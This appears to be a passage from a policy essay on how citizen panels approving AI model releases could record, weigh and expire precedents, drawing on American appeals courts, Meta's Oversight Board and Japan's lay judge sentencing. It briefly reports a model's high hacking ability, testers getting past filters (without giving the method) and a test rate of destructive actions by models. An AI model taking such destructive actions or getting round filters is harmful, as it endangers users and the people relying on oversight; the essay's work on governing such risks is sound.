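A panel can ask how dangerous a model is, or how much danger it adds to what people can already get. The second question is fairer to a developer whose rivals already sell something similar. But if panels ask only the second question, each approval makes the next one easier. Model B adds little risk once model A is on sale, model C adds little once B is on sale, and eventually panels may approve a model that every one of them would have refused at the start.

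An entry should therefore record both answers. It should also list the alternatives the panel considered and mark those that were available only because an earlier panel approved them.

Panels must also compare a new model with what users can actually obtain. Fable 5 was on general sale when Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, but its filters blocked public access to some of its hacking ability. A model with the same ability and no filters would add a good deal of risk. The weights of the earlier Kimi K3 are a better comparison, because anyone could already download them.

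### Coding the three releases

The table codes each release as its developer actually made it. "For" and "against" refer to approving that release, and "unclear" means the panel would need more evidence.

| Factor | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5, June | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October–November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Against: found thousands of serious flaws | Against: same class of model | Unclear: training left out attack material, but tests must show what ability remains |
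| Safeguards in the model or service | Against: not sufficient for general use | For: filters send risky queries to a weaker model | Unclear: users may be able to restore what training left out |
| Who can use it | For: over 50 chosen organisations | Against: the general public | Against: anyone who downloads it |
| Whether the developer can withdraw it | For: yes | For: yes | Against: no, once the weights are public |
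| What others already offer | Against: such abilities had yet to spread | Against: ahead of rivals on Anthropic's figures | For: Kimi K3 was already free to download |
| Main benefit | For: defenders can repair flaws early | For: help with general work and research | For: users can run and adapt it themselves |

The first cell is based on the developer's own account. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the flaws included some in every major operating system and web browser. A register should distinguish results reported by developers from those of outside testers.

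Mythos Preview and Fable 5 each have three factors for and three against, so they would tie in a simple count. But they differ on two factors, because Fable 5 had better safeguards and far more users. A panel that had refused to let the general public use Mythos Preview in April could consistently approve Fable 5 in June, because the new safeguards addressed the reason for refusing. Refusing the restricted April release and then approving the June one would be harder to explain, because the later panel would have to argue that filters protect the public better than a careful choice of users does.

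Mythos 5 is a useful comparison for Fable 5 because the two share a model and a launch date. A panel that approved Mythos 5 but refused Fable 5 would have to say that the filters were not good enough for the public, because the model's ability could not explain the difference.

A panel that approved Fable 5 could justify refusing Kimi K3.1 Pro because nobody can recall its weights if the protections fail. It could also justify approving both, arguing that Kimi K3 had already given the public most of the same abilities. Testers could check this argument by running the two Kimi models on the same tasks. The argument would fail if K3.1 Pro proved much better at hacking despite its altered training.

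The factor list should also state what does not count, because otherwise each panel could decide that for itself without saying so. For example, members might trust or distrust Moonshot because it is Chinese. If the scheme's designers think a developer's country is relevant, perhaps because a court there could not enforce the panel's conditions, they should list enforcement as a factor. Otherwise they should tell members to ignore nationality.

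### How a list of factors can tilt a comparison

Suppose the software ranks past releases by the share of factors on which they match the new one, ignoring any that are unclear. Kimi K3.1 Pro then matches Fable 5 on two of four factors, namely who can use it and its main benefit. If the designers replace the factor about withdrawal with three others (whether the developer can stop access, see misuse and repair the safeguards), the releases match on two of six, and the match falls from 50% to 33% although no fact has changed. If the software displays only releases that match on at least half of the factors, it will no longer show the Fable 5 entry.

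Rewording can have the opposite effect. Both companies took steps to limit help with hacking, so a factor worded that way would count for approval in both columns, and the match would rise from two of four to three of five, or 60%. A factor about whether the developer blocks dangerous requests during use would instead distinguish the two releases. A developer preparing an application would have an obvious interest in which wording the scheme adopted.

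People can code the same facts in opposite ways. *Overview*, an unofficial guide to the Mythos Preview system card, describes the model as Anthropic's best-aligned, meaning that it behaved most nearly as intended, but also as the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. In a test, its rate of destructive actions was 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. One person might code this as a large improvement and another as a remaining danger. Both could be right, because total harm depends on how much people use the model as well as on the rate. If people gave the old model 10,000 tasks like those in the test and the new one a million, destructive actions would rise from 2,500 to 8,000. The register should therefore list the rate and the expected amount of use as separate factors.

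To limit these problems, the register can show where two releases match and differ without adding the matches into a score. The citizens who adopt the list of questions for panels can also adopt the list of factors, again when no application is pending. Two people should code every release without seeing each other's answers, and do so before the panel votes, so that nobody can adjust the codes to fit the decision. If they often disagree about one factor, its wording is probably too vague.

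Coders also need a way to mark missing information. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose its training data or methods for the June models. A register should therefore code "attack material left out of training" as "not disclosed" for Fable 5, because "no" would make the difference from Kimi K3.1 Pro look better established than it is. Information will also be missing for old releases when a scheme adds a factor years later. Staff can code those releases then, but they will already know how the releases turned out, so they should date the new codes and leave the original ones visible.

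Language models could search the reasons for past decisions as well as the codes. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for ethics boards, and attributes some of their inconsistency to the lack of a searchable database. The software would turn passages into lists of numbers so that it could find those with similar meanings even when the words differ. It could also warn a board that a draft decision conflicted with an earlier one. The paper calls for pilot studies and warns that board members may rely on the software too much. A further problem for release panels is that the company that makes the search model could be the applicant or its rival. Panels could run each search with models from two companies and compare the results with a plain search by factor.

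### Secret and hazardous details

Some of the most important facts about a release are unsafe to publish. A list of the software flaws that Mythos Preview found would have helped criminals until companies fixed the flaws. A description of how testers got past a filter would let others repeat the attack. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and researchers' similar worries about disclosing their ideas have held back registers of ethics decisions.

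The simplest way to handle details that can't be made public is to redact them. *Opening Closed Doors* (2018) notes that ethics boards in Maryland must let anyone who asks inspect their final minutes within 30 days, but may black out confidential parts. For AI releases, staff should replace each removed detail with a statement of what it showed. For example, "Testers got past the filter in four of 600 attempts, using a method that needs no special skill" gives later panels what they need without describing the method. To check a redaction, someone who has seen only the public entry can code its factors. If the codes differ from those based on the full entry, the redaction has removed too much.

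Delaying publication suits information that needs to stay secret only for a time, such as flaws awaiting repair. But Stark warned the National Academies that records from completed projects go out of date sooner, which would be a serious drawback for AI. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were released less than three months apart. If a scheme had withheld its entries for a year, the June and October panels would have decided without knowing what the April panel had said.

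Murphy also mentions the option of publishing only successful applications, but accepts that this could undermine transparency. It would be particularly harmful here because later panels would see only approvals, even if earlier panels had refused half of all requests, and developers could not learn which safeguards panels had found unconvincing.

Some facts that panels need cannot be made public. These could go in a sealed part of the entry that only panels can read, but every reader adds some risk of a leak. If each member of a panel of 101 had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the contents on, the chance of a leak would be about 10% after one panel and 64% after ten. If only five members, drawn by lot, read the sealed part and answered the others' questions, the chance after ten panels would be about 5%. Those five would gain influence over the rest, so the sealed part should be short,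 and a specialist from outside the secretariat should be present to correct mistakes. The sealed part should not include working instructions for an attack, because no panel needs them to reach a decision.

Sealing can also lower the quality of reasons. *Opening Closed Doors* cites a study of American appeals courts in which many unpublished opinions failed basic standards, such as giving a rationale. Courts may take less care over opinions they do not publish, though they may also choose not to publish opinions in cases that seem to need little explanation. An outside reviewer, not the developer or the secretariat, should approve each sealed passage and set a date for reconsidering it.

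A developer must be able to answer a precedent that counts against it, even if part of the entry is sealed. Suppose two releases have identical public entries, but one panel approved the first and another refused the second because a sealed test had revealed a way round the model's filter. The public entry for the refusal should record that the panel refused because of a sealed result about safeguards. If a later panel wants to rely on that refusal against a different developer, that developer should receive a summary of the weakness and a chance to show that its own filter does not share it.

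## Deciding how far an earlier decision binds

A panel may find in the register that an earlier panel approved a model very similar to one that most of its own members want to refuse. The scheme needs a rule on whether those members can ignore the earlier decision, must explain why they disagree with it, or must follow it.

### Five degrees of force

A scheme can give past decisions no weight. Each panel is then free to decide for itself, and a mistake affects only one release, but decisions will vary a lot. Suppose ten panels each judge a nearly identical release that should be approved, and each panel approves with probability 0.66, the figure calculated earlier for panels of 101 with shared influences. On average, 3.4 of the ten panels will get it wrong, and the chance that all ten agree is below 2%.

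Panels can also treat past decisions as evidence, much like an expert's opinion, and give them whatever weight they seem to deserve. If panels are right 66% of the time, one past approval multiplies the odds that approval is right by 0.66/0.34, or about 1.9. This approach leaves panels free to decide differently and should usually reduce error. But after two approvals in a row, a third panel that leans towards refusal has good reason to approve anyway. Its approval then gives a fourth panel no new information, so a long run of agreement can rest on the judgement of only two panels.

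Under a duty to answer, a panel may depart from a precedent but must explain why in its written reasons. Japan requires something similar of courts that include citizens when their sentences fall outside the usual range. A panel that can explain a past mistake can correct it immediately. A determined panel can always write some explanation, so the gain in consistency depends on how hard panels find it to write a convincing one.

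Courts in England and the United States mostly work under a stronger duty, to follow a precedent or distinguish it. They must treat the earlier decision as correct even if they disagree with it. *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* contrasts this with analogy, which people use to make the best decision now. Under the courts' rule, panels would give similar cases similar answers and stay free to respond to new features, but they would repeat a mistake until somebody with the power to overrule it did so.

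This duty means little if any difference is enough to satisfy it, since no two releases are identical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a court may not distinguish a precedent in a way that implies it was wrong. Panel members could ask whether someone who agreed with the first decision would think the difference justifies another answer. That person might well think so if the new developer plans to publish the weights, but would not if the new model merely writes better poetry.

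A strict duty goes further by making panels apply the earlier decision's stated rule to every release it covers, whatever else is new. All ten panels in the example would then agree, but the average number of mistakes would still be 3.4, because there is a 34% chance that the first panel is wrong and the other nine repeat its mistake. To reduce error, the organisers have to improve the first decision. If three separate panels hear the first release and their majority binds the rest, the chance of getting the whole series wrong falls to 27%. A strict duty is suitable only when a developer resubmits an unchanged system without new evidence, because it stops panels from responding to anything the first panel did not consider.

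### The case for judging afresh

People who come to doubt one of their own past decisions normally reconsider it, so it seems odd to make a panel follow an earlier decision that it thinks is wrong. The usual defence is that like cases deserve like treatment. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "Equality does not demand the repetition of mistakes." A developer that won approval by mistake was lucky, and its luck doesn't entitle a rival to approval too.

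There is also a democratic objection to binding later panels when members are chosen by lottery. The citizens who sit in October represent the public just as well as those who sat in April, and they have six more months of evidence. Developers' expectations are a weak reason to bind the October panel, because developers are entitled to expect panels to follow precedent only if those running the scheme have told them that panels will. Those running it could equally well announce that every panel judges afresh.

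This argument assumes that the earlier panel made a mistake. If a question has several acceptable answers, the earlier panel chose one of them, and a later panel that chooses another treats two developers differently for no good reason. Many questions about whether a benefit justifies a risk probably have more than one acceptable answer.

Even when a yes-or-no question has one right answer, two equally reliable panels that see the same evidence and disagree are equally likely to be wrong. Letting the later panel depart from the earlier decision then makes decisions less predictable without making them more accurate. It also weakens developers' incentive to pay for safeguards and encourages them to resubmit unchanged systems.

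These replies justify giving precedents some force, but how much should depend on the question. Whether safeguards work has a right answer, so a later panel should be free to depart from an earlier finding as soon as there is new evidence. There may be no right answer about whether a benefit justifies a risk, so panels should follow earlier decisions on that, or explain how the new case differs, at least for a few years, until public values may have changed.

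A panel deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights should be free to depart from earlier approvals, as long as it explains why. Otherwise a panel that thought an earlier approval was a mistake would have to repeat it, and published weights can't be recalled. This freedom means that one developer may publish its weights while a later panel refuses a rival with an equally good case, but the rival will get an explanation and can apply again.

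### Two models of what a precedent settles

The duty to follow or distinguish a precedent requires a definition of when the precedent applies. The philosopher John Horty has developed two, one of which draws on work by the legal theorist Grant Lamond. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) sets out both definitions, which describe each case by its factors.

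Suppose a register records two factors for approval (outside testers found the safeguards strong, and the developer can withdraw the model) and two against (the model is very good at hacking, and the public can use it). Suppose also that an earlier panel approved a model called Kestrel and gave its strong safeguards as the reason. Kestrel's developer could also withdraw it. The model was very good at hacking, but only a few chosen companies could use it.

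The result model ignores that reason and looks only at the facts and the outcome. A past approval binds a later panel if the new release has every factor for approval that the precedent had, and no factor against approval that the precedent lacked. In symbols, X⁺ and X⁻ are the precedent's factors for and against, and Y⁺ and Y⁻ are the new release's. The panel must approve if

X⁺ ⊆ Y⁺ and Y⁻ ⊆ X⁻

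where A ⊆ B means that everything in A is also in B. For a past refusal, the two sides swap places.

Under the reason model, each decision ranks the reason the panel gave above all the opposing factors in that case, singly or together. The Kestrel decision therefore ranks strong safeguards above hacking ability. A later panel may make any decision that does not contradict the rankings already in the register. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as building a shared ranking of reasons case by case.

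The table applies both models to four new releases, also invented.

| Release | Strong safeguards (for) | Developer can withdraw it (for) | Very good at hacking (against) | Public can use it (against) | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel (precedent) | yes | yes | yes | no | approved | approved because of safeguards |
| Merlin | yes | yes | yes | no | must approve | must approve |
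| Osprey | yes | yes | yes | yes | may distinguish and refuse | may distinguish and refuse, citing public use |
| Plover | no | yes | yes | no | open | open |
| Wren | yes | no | yes | no | open | must approve |

Merlin has the same factors as Kestrel, which was approved, so the panel must approve Merlin too. It can't refuse Merlin for its hacking ability, because Kestrel had the same ability and the earlier panel decided that the safeguards outweighed it. Osprey adds public use, which the Kestrel panel never had to weigh, so a panel may refuse Osprey. Plover lacks the strong safeguards that justified approving Kestrel, so the panel can decide either way.

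The two models differ on Wren, whose developer would give copies of the weights to a few companies and could not get them back. Under the result model, the panel is free to approve or refuse, because Kestrel's developer could withdraw the model, which favoured approval, and Wren's could not. Under the reason model, the panel must approve, because the Kestrel panel cited only the safeguards. The Kestrel panel might have refused if the developer had been unable to withdraw the model, but it did not say so in its reasons. The Heron 2 panel avoided this problem by citing the developer's ability to withdraw the model and stating that publishing the weights would have changed its answer.

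A panel's reason for refusing a release can also be too broad. Suppose a panel refuses Osprey and cites only public use. Under the reason model, public use then outweighs strong safeguards and the ability to withdraw combined. A later panel would have to refuse another public model with both protections, even if it were poor at hacking. If the Osprey panel had cited public use and hacking ability together, the later panel could approve that model. Panels should therefore name every factor their decision depended on.

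#### How the factor list changes what binds

If the register listed "the developer cannot withdraw the model" as a factor against approval, Wren would have a new factor against it, and a panel could distinguish Kestrel under either model of precedent. But the absence of a good feature does not always count against a release. In Mullins's example of a trade secrets dispute, bribing a rival's employee counts against a company, but not bribing one does not count in its favor. The citizens who adopt the factor list should therefore decide separately for each factor whether its absence counts.

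Precedents bind less often when the list of factors is long. Four factors allow 16 combinations, and the Kestrel approval settles two of them under the result model and four under the reason model. If the list had six factors on each side, and an approved release had four for and three against, the precedent would settle one combination in 128 under the result model. Under the reason model, it would settle one in 16 if the panel gave a single factor as its reason. Real releases will not be spread evenly over the combinations, but panels in a scheme with dozens of factors and a dozen decisions a year would rarely find a binding precedent.

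Both models also leave out matters of degree, so safeguards that fail four times in 600 attempts and safeguards that fail 20 times might both count as "strong". They leave out intermediate steps too, such as first deciding whether the safeguards are adequate. If panels vote on a list of questions, a scheme can partly fix this by using precedents for each question separately, but the order of applications will then influence the answers.

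The result model is the safer basis for a firm duty because it does not depend on how well a panel drafted its reasons, but the reason model gives developers more guidance. A scheme could use both. Panels would have to follow or distinguish a precedent that binds under the result model, but could depart from one that binds only under the reason model if they explained why. The Wren panel could then refuse approval, but would have to explain why the ability to withdraw the AI model mattered.

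#### Rewriting an earlier panel's reasons

A panel that wanted to refuse Wren might instead claim that the Kestrel panel had relied on both the safeguards and the ability to withdraw the model. Mullins calls this "restrictive reinterpretation" and shows that if later courts may do it without limit, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model. Those courts could rewrite each reason to include every factor that favoured the outcome, so the original reasons would have no force of their own.

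When a panel distinguishes a precedent, it adds a new ranking to the register and leaves the old ones in place. Rewriting the precedent's reasons removes rankings, so Mullins treats it as a limited form of overruling. A release scheme should count rewriting as a departure from the precedent, so that a panel cannot present it as ordinary distinguishing. This rule is easier to enforce than in courts because the register records how many members relied on each argument.

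### The American rule that panels follow earlier panels

The US federal courts of appeals have long used changing panels. Each court has a permanent group of judges but hears most cases in panels of three. A federal statute, published by govinfo, lets a majority of a court's active judges order a hearing before the full court.

Duvall's *Resolving Intra-Circuit Splits in the Federal Courts of Appeal* reports that every federal court of appeals has a rule that a panel may not overrule an earlier panel. Heytens, a judge on the Fourth Circuit, wrote that a published opinion's ruling on a legal issue binds all later panels unless the Supreme Court or the full court abrogates it.

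Edmondson (2007) applied the rule for the Eleventh Circuit in *Atlantic Sounding Co. v. Townsend*. Edgar Townsend, a tugboat crew member, said he had injured his shoulder on deck and his employer had refused to pay for his care and living costs. He asked for punitive damages. A panel of the same court had allowed such damages in 1987. But in 1990 the Supreme Court denied a different kind of compensation in a case about a seaman's death, and its reasoning arguably counted against Townsend too.

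The 2007 panel followed the 1987 decision. Under the Eleventh Circuit's rule, a Supreme Court decision frees a panel from precedent only if it is "clearly on point", and a flaw in the earlier panel's reasoning is never enough. Judge Carnes agreed, though he accepted that the court might have decided differently in 1987 if the later Supreme Court case had been available. He argued that without the rule every sitting would become "a series of do-overs", and noted that the full court could still reconsider the issue.

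A release scheme should set a lower bar for new evidence. If testers break a filter built the same way as one an earlier panel trusted, a later panel should be free to reconsider the earlier decision, even if nobody has yet broken that exact filter.

#### How well the rule works

Duvall reports that even with this rule and professional judges, conflicts between panels of the same court are "not uncommon", but gives no rate. Sometimes the second panel and the lawyers fail to find the earlier decision. Sometimes the panel relies on a difference that does not matter. Duvall also mentions a more controversial explanation, that a panel may deliberately leave out the earlier case to get a different result. A good register should prevent most failures to find an earlier decision, but not the other two problems.

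The courts also disagree about what a third panel should do when it finds two conflicting precedents. In most, the panel must follow the earlier one. This rule is predictable, and panels gain nothing by departing from precedent, but it can preserve a mistake just because it came first. The Eighth Circuit lets the third panel choose. The panel can then pick the better decision, but this freedom may encourage panels to create conflicts. The Ninth Circuit makes the panel ask for a full-court hearing. Some courts also let a panel overrule a precedent if it first circulates its draft to all the active judges for approval.

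Conflicts can also arise when panels sit at the same time. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) points out that a decision cannot bind a court ruling on the same day or in the same week, because the reasons for the decision may not be published yet. Suppose two models have exactly the same three factors as Kestrel, and one release panel approves the first while another refuses the second. The result model then requires the next panel both to approve and to refuse a third model with exactly those factors. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) works through a similar contradiction. A decision should therefore bind only panels that start work after its publication, and conflicting decisions should bind no panel until the scheme has resolved the conflict.

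#### A substitute for the full court

Since a lottery scheme has no permanent members who could meet as a full court, it could send a disputed precedent to three new panels and let a majority of the panels replace it. This would be more reliable than one panel three times the size, because an influence shared by one panel's members would not reach the others.

Judges often follow a precedent while stating that they disagree with it. Release panels could do the same, and a two-thirds vote that the precedent was wrong could trigger the review. The applicant would have to wait for the result or accept the old rule in the meantime. Since each review needs three panels, the scheme could run only a few, and should reserve them for precedents that affect several pending or likely applications.

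### Meta's persuasive precedents

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, uses a weaker rule. Under its charter (Oversight Board, 2023), the board has 11 to 40 members, and a panel of them reviews each standard case. Past decisions have "precedential value", and panels should view them as "highly persuasive" when the facts, the policies or other factors are substantially similar. The charter does not define "substantially similar" or require a panel to explain why it departs from an earlier decision. The rule is stronger than treating earlier decisions only as information, but weaker than a duty to answer them.

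Other provisions make up for some of this. The board aims to choose cases that will guide future decisions, and it keeps a public database of them. Each panel's draft normally goes to all members before publication, and a majority of the whole board can send the case to a new panel. This review catches conflicts before a decision takes effect, whereas a full-court rehearing usually comes afterwards. Release panels have no wider membership to review their drafts. The scheme could send drafts to members of recent panels, but they would be inclined to defend their own decisions.

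There seems to be no published count of how often the board's panels follow earlier decisions, so the effect of the rule is unknown. According to *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, the board has issued only 12 to 16 decisions a year, which leaves its panels few precedents on any one subject. Release panels could easily have few precedents too.

*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* complains that the board's decisions "technically bind no one". The charter commits Meta to carry out each decision unless doing so could break the law, but the board has no legal authority of its own. This problem is separate from precedent, because release panels could follow earlier panels' decisions faithfully and still achieve nothing if developers were free to ignore them.

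### When a precedent should expire

A refusal can lose its point once people can get an equally capable system elsewhere, which may happen within months. For each major downloadable model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a general index of ability to the downloadable model's release. At release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, Llama 3.1 405B was 71, Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best downloadable model, and its gap had grown to 93 days.

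Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Whether an equal system appears to exist can therefore depend on who chose the test.

Suppose a panel had refused to approve Fable 5 in June because of its hacking ability. By 4 November at the latest, 148 days after Fable 5's release, anybody could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher general score. But Moonshot had left cyberattack material out of that model's training, so the general score does not show that it was as good at hacking. The refusal would still have served a purpose until testers found a downloadable model that matched Fable 5 at hacking.

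When a precedent expires, it should stop binding later panels. Its expiry should not turn an old refusal into an approval or withdraw a product that a panel has already approved. The next panel would judge the release afresh, considering its total danger as well as what it adds to existing models.

#### Fixed dates, triggers and reconfirmation

A fixed end date is the simplest option, and developers can plan around it, but no single period suits every case. If refusals had bound later panels for 182 days, all five of Raschka's downloadable models would have caught up 7 to 118 days before the period ended. With a 90-day period, only Kimi K3.1 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B would have caught up in time, and the other three refusals would have expired while they still served a purpose.

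Alternatively, specified events can trigger a review. Each panel already has to state what would have changed its answer, and the scheme can use that statement as the trigger. For a refusal based on a model's hacking ability, the trigger might be that a downloadable model scores as well as the refused one on the tests named in the register. For an approval, it might be that somebody breaks the safeguards the panel relied on. Event triggers follow the reason for a decision more closely than dates do, but someone must judge whether the event has happened. Developers will favour whichever test shows that rivals have caught up, so the panel should name the test when it decides, and outside testers should run it.

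Under a duty to reconfirm, a precedent lapses unless a new panel votes to keep it. This gives later citizens a regular say, but it takes a lot of time. If a scheme makes 14 decisions a year and must reconfirm each one annually, its panels could face 28 old decisions as well as 14 new ones in the third year. Reconfirmation also makes a precedent's survival depend on who happens to be selected. A precedent that each panel would keep with probability 0.66 has only a 29% chance of surviving three votes, even if nothing relevant has changed.

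Combining these approaches would work better. Technical findings can expire when a specified event occurs, or after perhaps a year in case nobody notices the event. Judgements about whether a benefit justifies a risk have no obvious event to end them, so they could last for two or three years. Reconfirmation is worth the effort only for the few precedents that many later panels have used, and three panels should vote on each of those so that one unusual panel cannot remove it.

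## Showing citizens past decisions and reviewing departures

In Japan's criminal courts, randomly selected citizens have consulted a record of past decisions since 2009, and higher courts can overturn their sentences for departing from it without good reason. Six citizens sit with three professional judges to try the most serious charges, such as murder and arson. The court draws new citizens from the electoral roll for each case, and all nine decide on both guilt and sentence. By the end of February 2024, according to *Japan's Lay Judge System Marks 15 Years*, 124,017 people had served as lay judges or alternates, and these courts had tried 16,387 defendants. These courts differ from a release panel mainly because a third of the people deciding are professional judges.

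### The sentencing database

Japanese law gives courts a wide choice of punishments. For murder, a court can impose death, life imprisonment or a term of five to twenty years. In *Citizen Participation in Criminal Trials and Reformation of Criminal Justice in Japan*, Inouye explains that professional judges had gradually settled on an unwritten "market price" for each kind of crime. Inouye, who chaired a government committee that worked out the new system of citizen participation, writes that citizens serving for the first and probably only time would not know this market price. If the judges led them to it, the citizens would add little, but if every court started from nothing, similar crimes could get very different sentences.

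The Supreme Court's administrative office responded with a database of sentences since April 2008. Users describe a case by more than ten factors, including premeditation, motive, weapon and number of victims. The system then shows the range and distribution of sentences in similar cases, optionally as a graph. Prosecutors and defence lawyers can use it too, so the sentences they propose may already reflect the same figures.

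A study group of judges and scholars also recommended a two-step method. The court first sets a basic range of sentences based on how and why the defendant committed the crime and what resulted. It then considers the defendant's background, the victims' feelings and public opinion, but only to choose a sentence within that range.

*The Impact of Previous Sentencing Trends on Lay Judges' Sentencing Decisions* (Saeki and Watamura, 2018) reports that, under an official manual from 2012, judges should choose the search terms together with the citizens and show the results even to citizens who do not want to see them. Release panels should have a similar rule, because if some panels looked at past cases and others chose not to, that alone could make their decisions differ.

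### Fifteen years instead of ten

The Supreme Court of Japan's *平成２５年（あ）第６８９号 傷害致死被告事件* (2014) concerned a couple who had repeatedly abused their youngest daughter. In January 2010 the father struck the 20-month-old girl on the head so hard that she hit the floor, and she died of the brain injury in March. The prosecutor asked for ten years in prison for each parent. The court of citizens and judges gave each 15, pointing to recent laws and to social attitudes that demanded more protection for children. The High Court upheld the sentences, but on 24 July 2014 the Supreme Court cut them to ten years for the father and eight for the mother.

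The 15-year terms were legal, since the maximum for the offence was 20 years, but they were unusual. Umeda's *Sentencing of Parents who Kill Children in Japan* gives a non-exhaustive list of 14 cases from 2002 to 2014 in which abuse or neglect killed one child. In the 13 besides this one, no court went above the prosecutor's request, and the longest sentence for causing death by injury was 11 years, in a case that also involved confinement.

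The Supreme Court allowed citizens to change the usual level of punishment. As Inouye summarises the judgment, courts should take the general trend as their first guide and may depart from it if they show reasonable grounds. The parents' trial court had not given a "concrete and persuasive basis" (Umeda's translation) for the longer terms. Inouye thinks the Supreme Court was applying the two-step method, in which public concern about abuse can affect a sentence only within the basic range.

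In a separate opinion, Justice Yu Shiraki suggested that the professional judges might not have made sure the citizens understood the basis of sentencing, and that the citizens might have relied on intuition. Umeda doubts that a better explanation would necessarily have persuaded them. They may have understood the usual sentences and thought them too short.

The trial court's reason was that public values had changed. Citizens are well placed to say so, but one panel's vote cannot establish it. A release scheme could therefore let a single panel depart from precedent because of new evidence, but require the votes of several panels, or a repeated survey, before accepting that public values have changed.

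### Two death sentences

On 3 February 2015, Japan's Supreme Court upheld High Court rulings that had replaced two death sentences from lay judge trials with life imprisonment. The court had never before upheld such a reversal, according to The Japan Times' *Supreme Court nullifies two death sentences handed lay judge trials* (2015).

The Supreme Court of Japan's *2013 (A) 1127* and *2013 (A) 1729* each dealt with a man whom the trial court had sentenced to death, although his case involved only one killing and nobody had proved that he planned it. In the first, the man broke into a Tokyo flat and stabbed a 74-year-old to death. He had left prison six months earlier, after serving 20 years for killing his wife and a child. In the second, the man killed a 21-year-old woman in her flat in Matsudo, near Tokyo, and set fire to it the next day. He also committed a series of robberies and sexual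 assaults within about two weeks of the killing.

The Supreme Court used the same reasoning in both decisions. It said that courts must examine past decisions to learn which factors have mattered, how much and why, and that their members must share those lessons and start their deliberation from them. It called detailed comparison with earlier cases "meaningless and inappropriate", because the relevant circumstances and their importance differ from case to case. If the members choose the death penalty, they must present "concrete and persuasive grounds" for finding it unavoidable. The same rules apply to courts made up only of professional judges.

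The court's own use of past cases shows how these instructions fit together. It noted that some courts had imposed death and others life imprisonment on people who had served a fixed prison term and then killed one person in a robbery, so finding the closest past case would have settled little. The court instead asked why a criminal record makes a crime worse, and concluded that the link between the old crime and the new one matters. The first defendant had killed his wife after a quarrel and his child in despair, and had later killed a stranger for money. These crimes were only weakly linked, so the trial court had given his record too much weight.

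A release panel could use a register in the same way. Suppose one panel refused to let a developer publish a model's weights because nobody could recall them once they were released, and another allowed publication because similar weights were already free to download. A new panel should take from these decisions that irreversibility matters less when the same ability is already available, and then ask whether that is true of the model it is reviewing. It would learn little by asking which of the two earlier models is more like its own.

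#### What Justice Chiba thought citizens were for

Justice Katsumi Chiba wrote a separate opinion, printed with both decisions, to answer the criticism that citizen participation is pointless if professional judges can change the result. He replied that parliament chose to keep the ordinary system of appeals, so it never assumed that courts with citizens would always be right. But he also said appeal judges should not change a sentence merely because it conflicts with their own professional sense.

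Chiba denied that the ruling obliges courts to follow past decisions. He told judges to explain what those decisions show about the importance of each factor, rather than use earlier sentences as an equation. The citizens then help to examine those factors in the case before them, assess how blameworthy the defendant is and decide whether the death penalty is unavoidable. Chiba expected their common sense to matter at this stage. Since people disagree about the death penalty, he also thought that taking part in such decisions would improve public understanding and strengthen the democratic basis of criminal justice.

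This leaves citizens less influence than it may seem to. If past decisions fix how much each factor matters, and judges explain those decisions, citizens can do little more than apply other people's values to new facts. Inouye points out that the 2015 decisions, unlike the 2014 judgment, did not mention changing the usual standard to reflect common sense. One explanation is that an execution is irreversible, which may justify a stricter rule for death sentences than for prison terms. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, so a release scheme could make it harder for a panel to allow publication against precedent.

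### What happened to sentences

In *The Limits of Change in Japanese Criminal Justice*, Johnson and Vanoverbeke count 48 sentences above the prosecutor's request from 2010 to 2013 and nine from 2014 to 2017, a fall of 81%. They attribute the fall to the appeal rulings, official memos and manuals, and above all the database. Fewer trials can explain only part of it, since the number of defendants tried by these courts dropped by 37% between 2011 and 2017. Prosecutors might also have started asking for longer sentences, which would make their requests harder to exceed. Such sentences were rare even before the fall, when the 12 a year affected about one defendant in a hundred.

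Average sentences hardly changed when citizens joined the courts. Inouye cites an official comparison that found that sentences for the same crimes had changed little, except that sex offenders got longer terms. Johnson and Vanoverbeke report that average sentences for homicide, robbery and arson before and after the reform look almost identical on a graph. But similar averages do not show that courts were consistent. The average sentence for a crime would be ten years if every court gave ten, or if half gave five and half gave 15.

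These comparisons also cannot isolate the effect of the database. Citizens had access to it from the start and always sat with professional judges, and appeal courts could correct the results. Nobody appears to have compared similar groups of citizens deciding real cases with and without the database.

Prosecutors also sought the death penalty less often. They asked for it against an average of 11.5 defendants a year from 1980 to 2009, but about half as many from 2010 to 2018. Johnson and Vanoverbeke attribute the decline partly to fewer murders and partly to prosecutors becoming more selective because they found the new courts less predictable. Developers might similarly bring only their safest products to a release panel, whose decisions would then look consistent because it rarely faced a hard case.

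The 2015 decisions did not end the disagreement over death sentences. In 2016 a court in Kobe sentenced a man to death for murdering a little girl. The Osaka High Court overturned the sentence the following year because he had not planned the killing and his method was not unprecedentedly cruel. By the end of 2018, courts with citizens had sentenced to death four defendants who had each killed one person. Appeal courts ruled on three of these sentences and reduced all three to life. The state executed the fourth defendant, who had withdrawn his appeal and may have died only because he did so.

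### Whether precedent defeats the purpose

After the 2014 judgment, The Japan Times warned that too much emphasis on precedent could defeat the purpose of having lay judges. Johnson and Vanoverbeke ask what the point is of letting citizens decide sentences that must match those of professional judges. Most former lay judges said they felt able to speak freely, but some complained that the professional judges steered them to a conclusion reached in advance, and some felt like "decorations".

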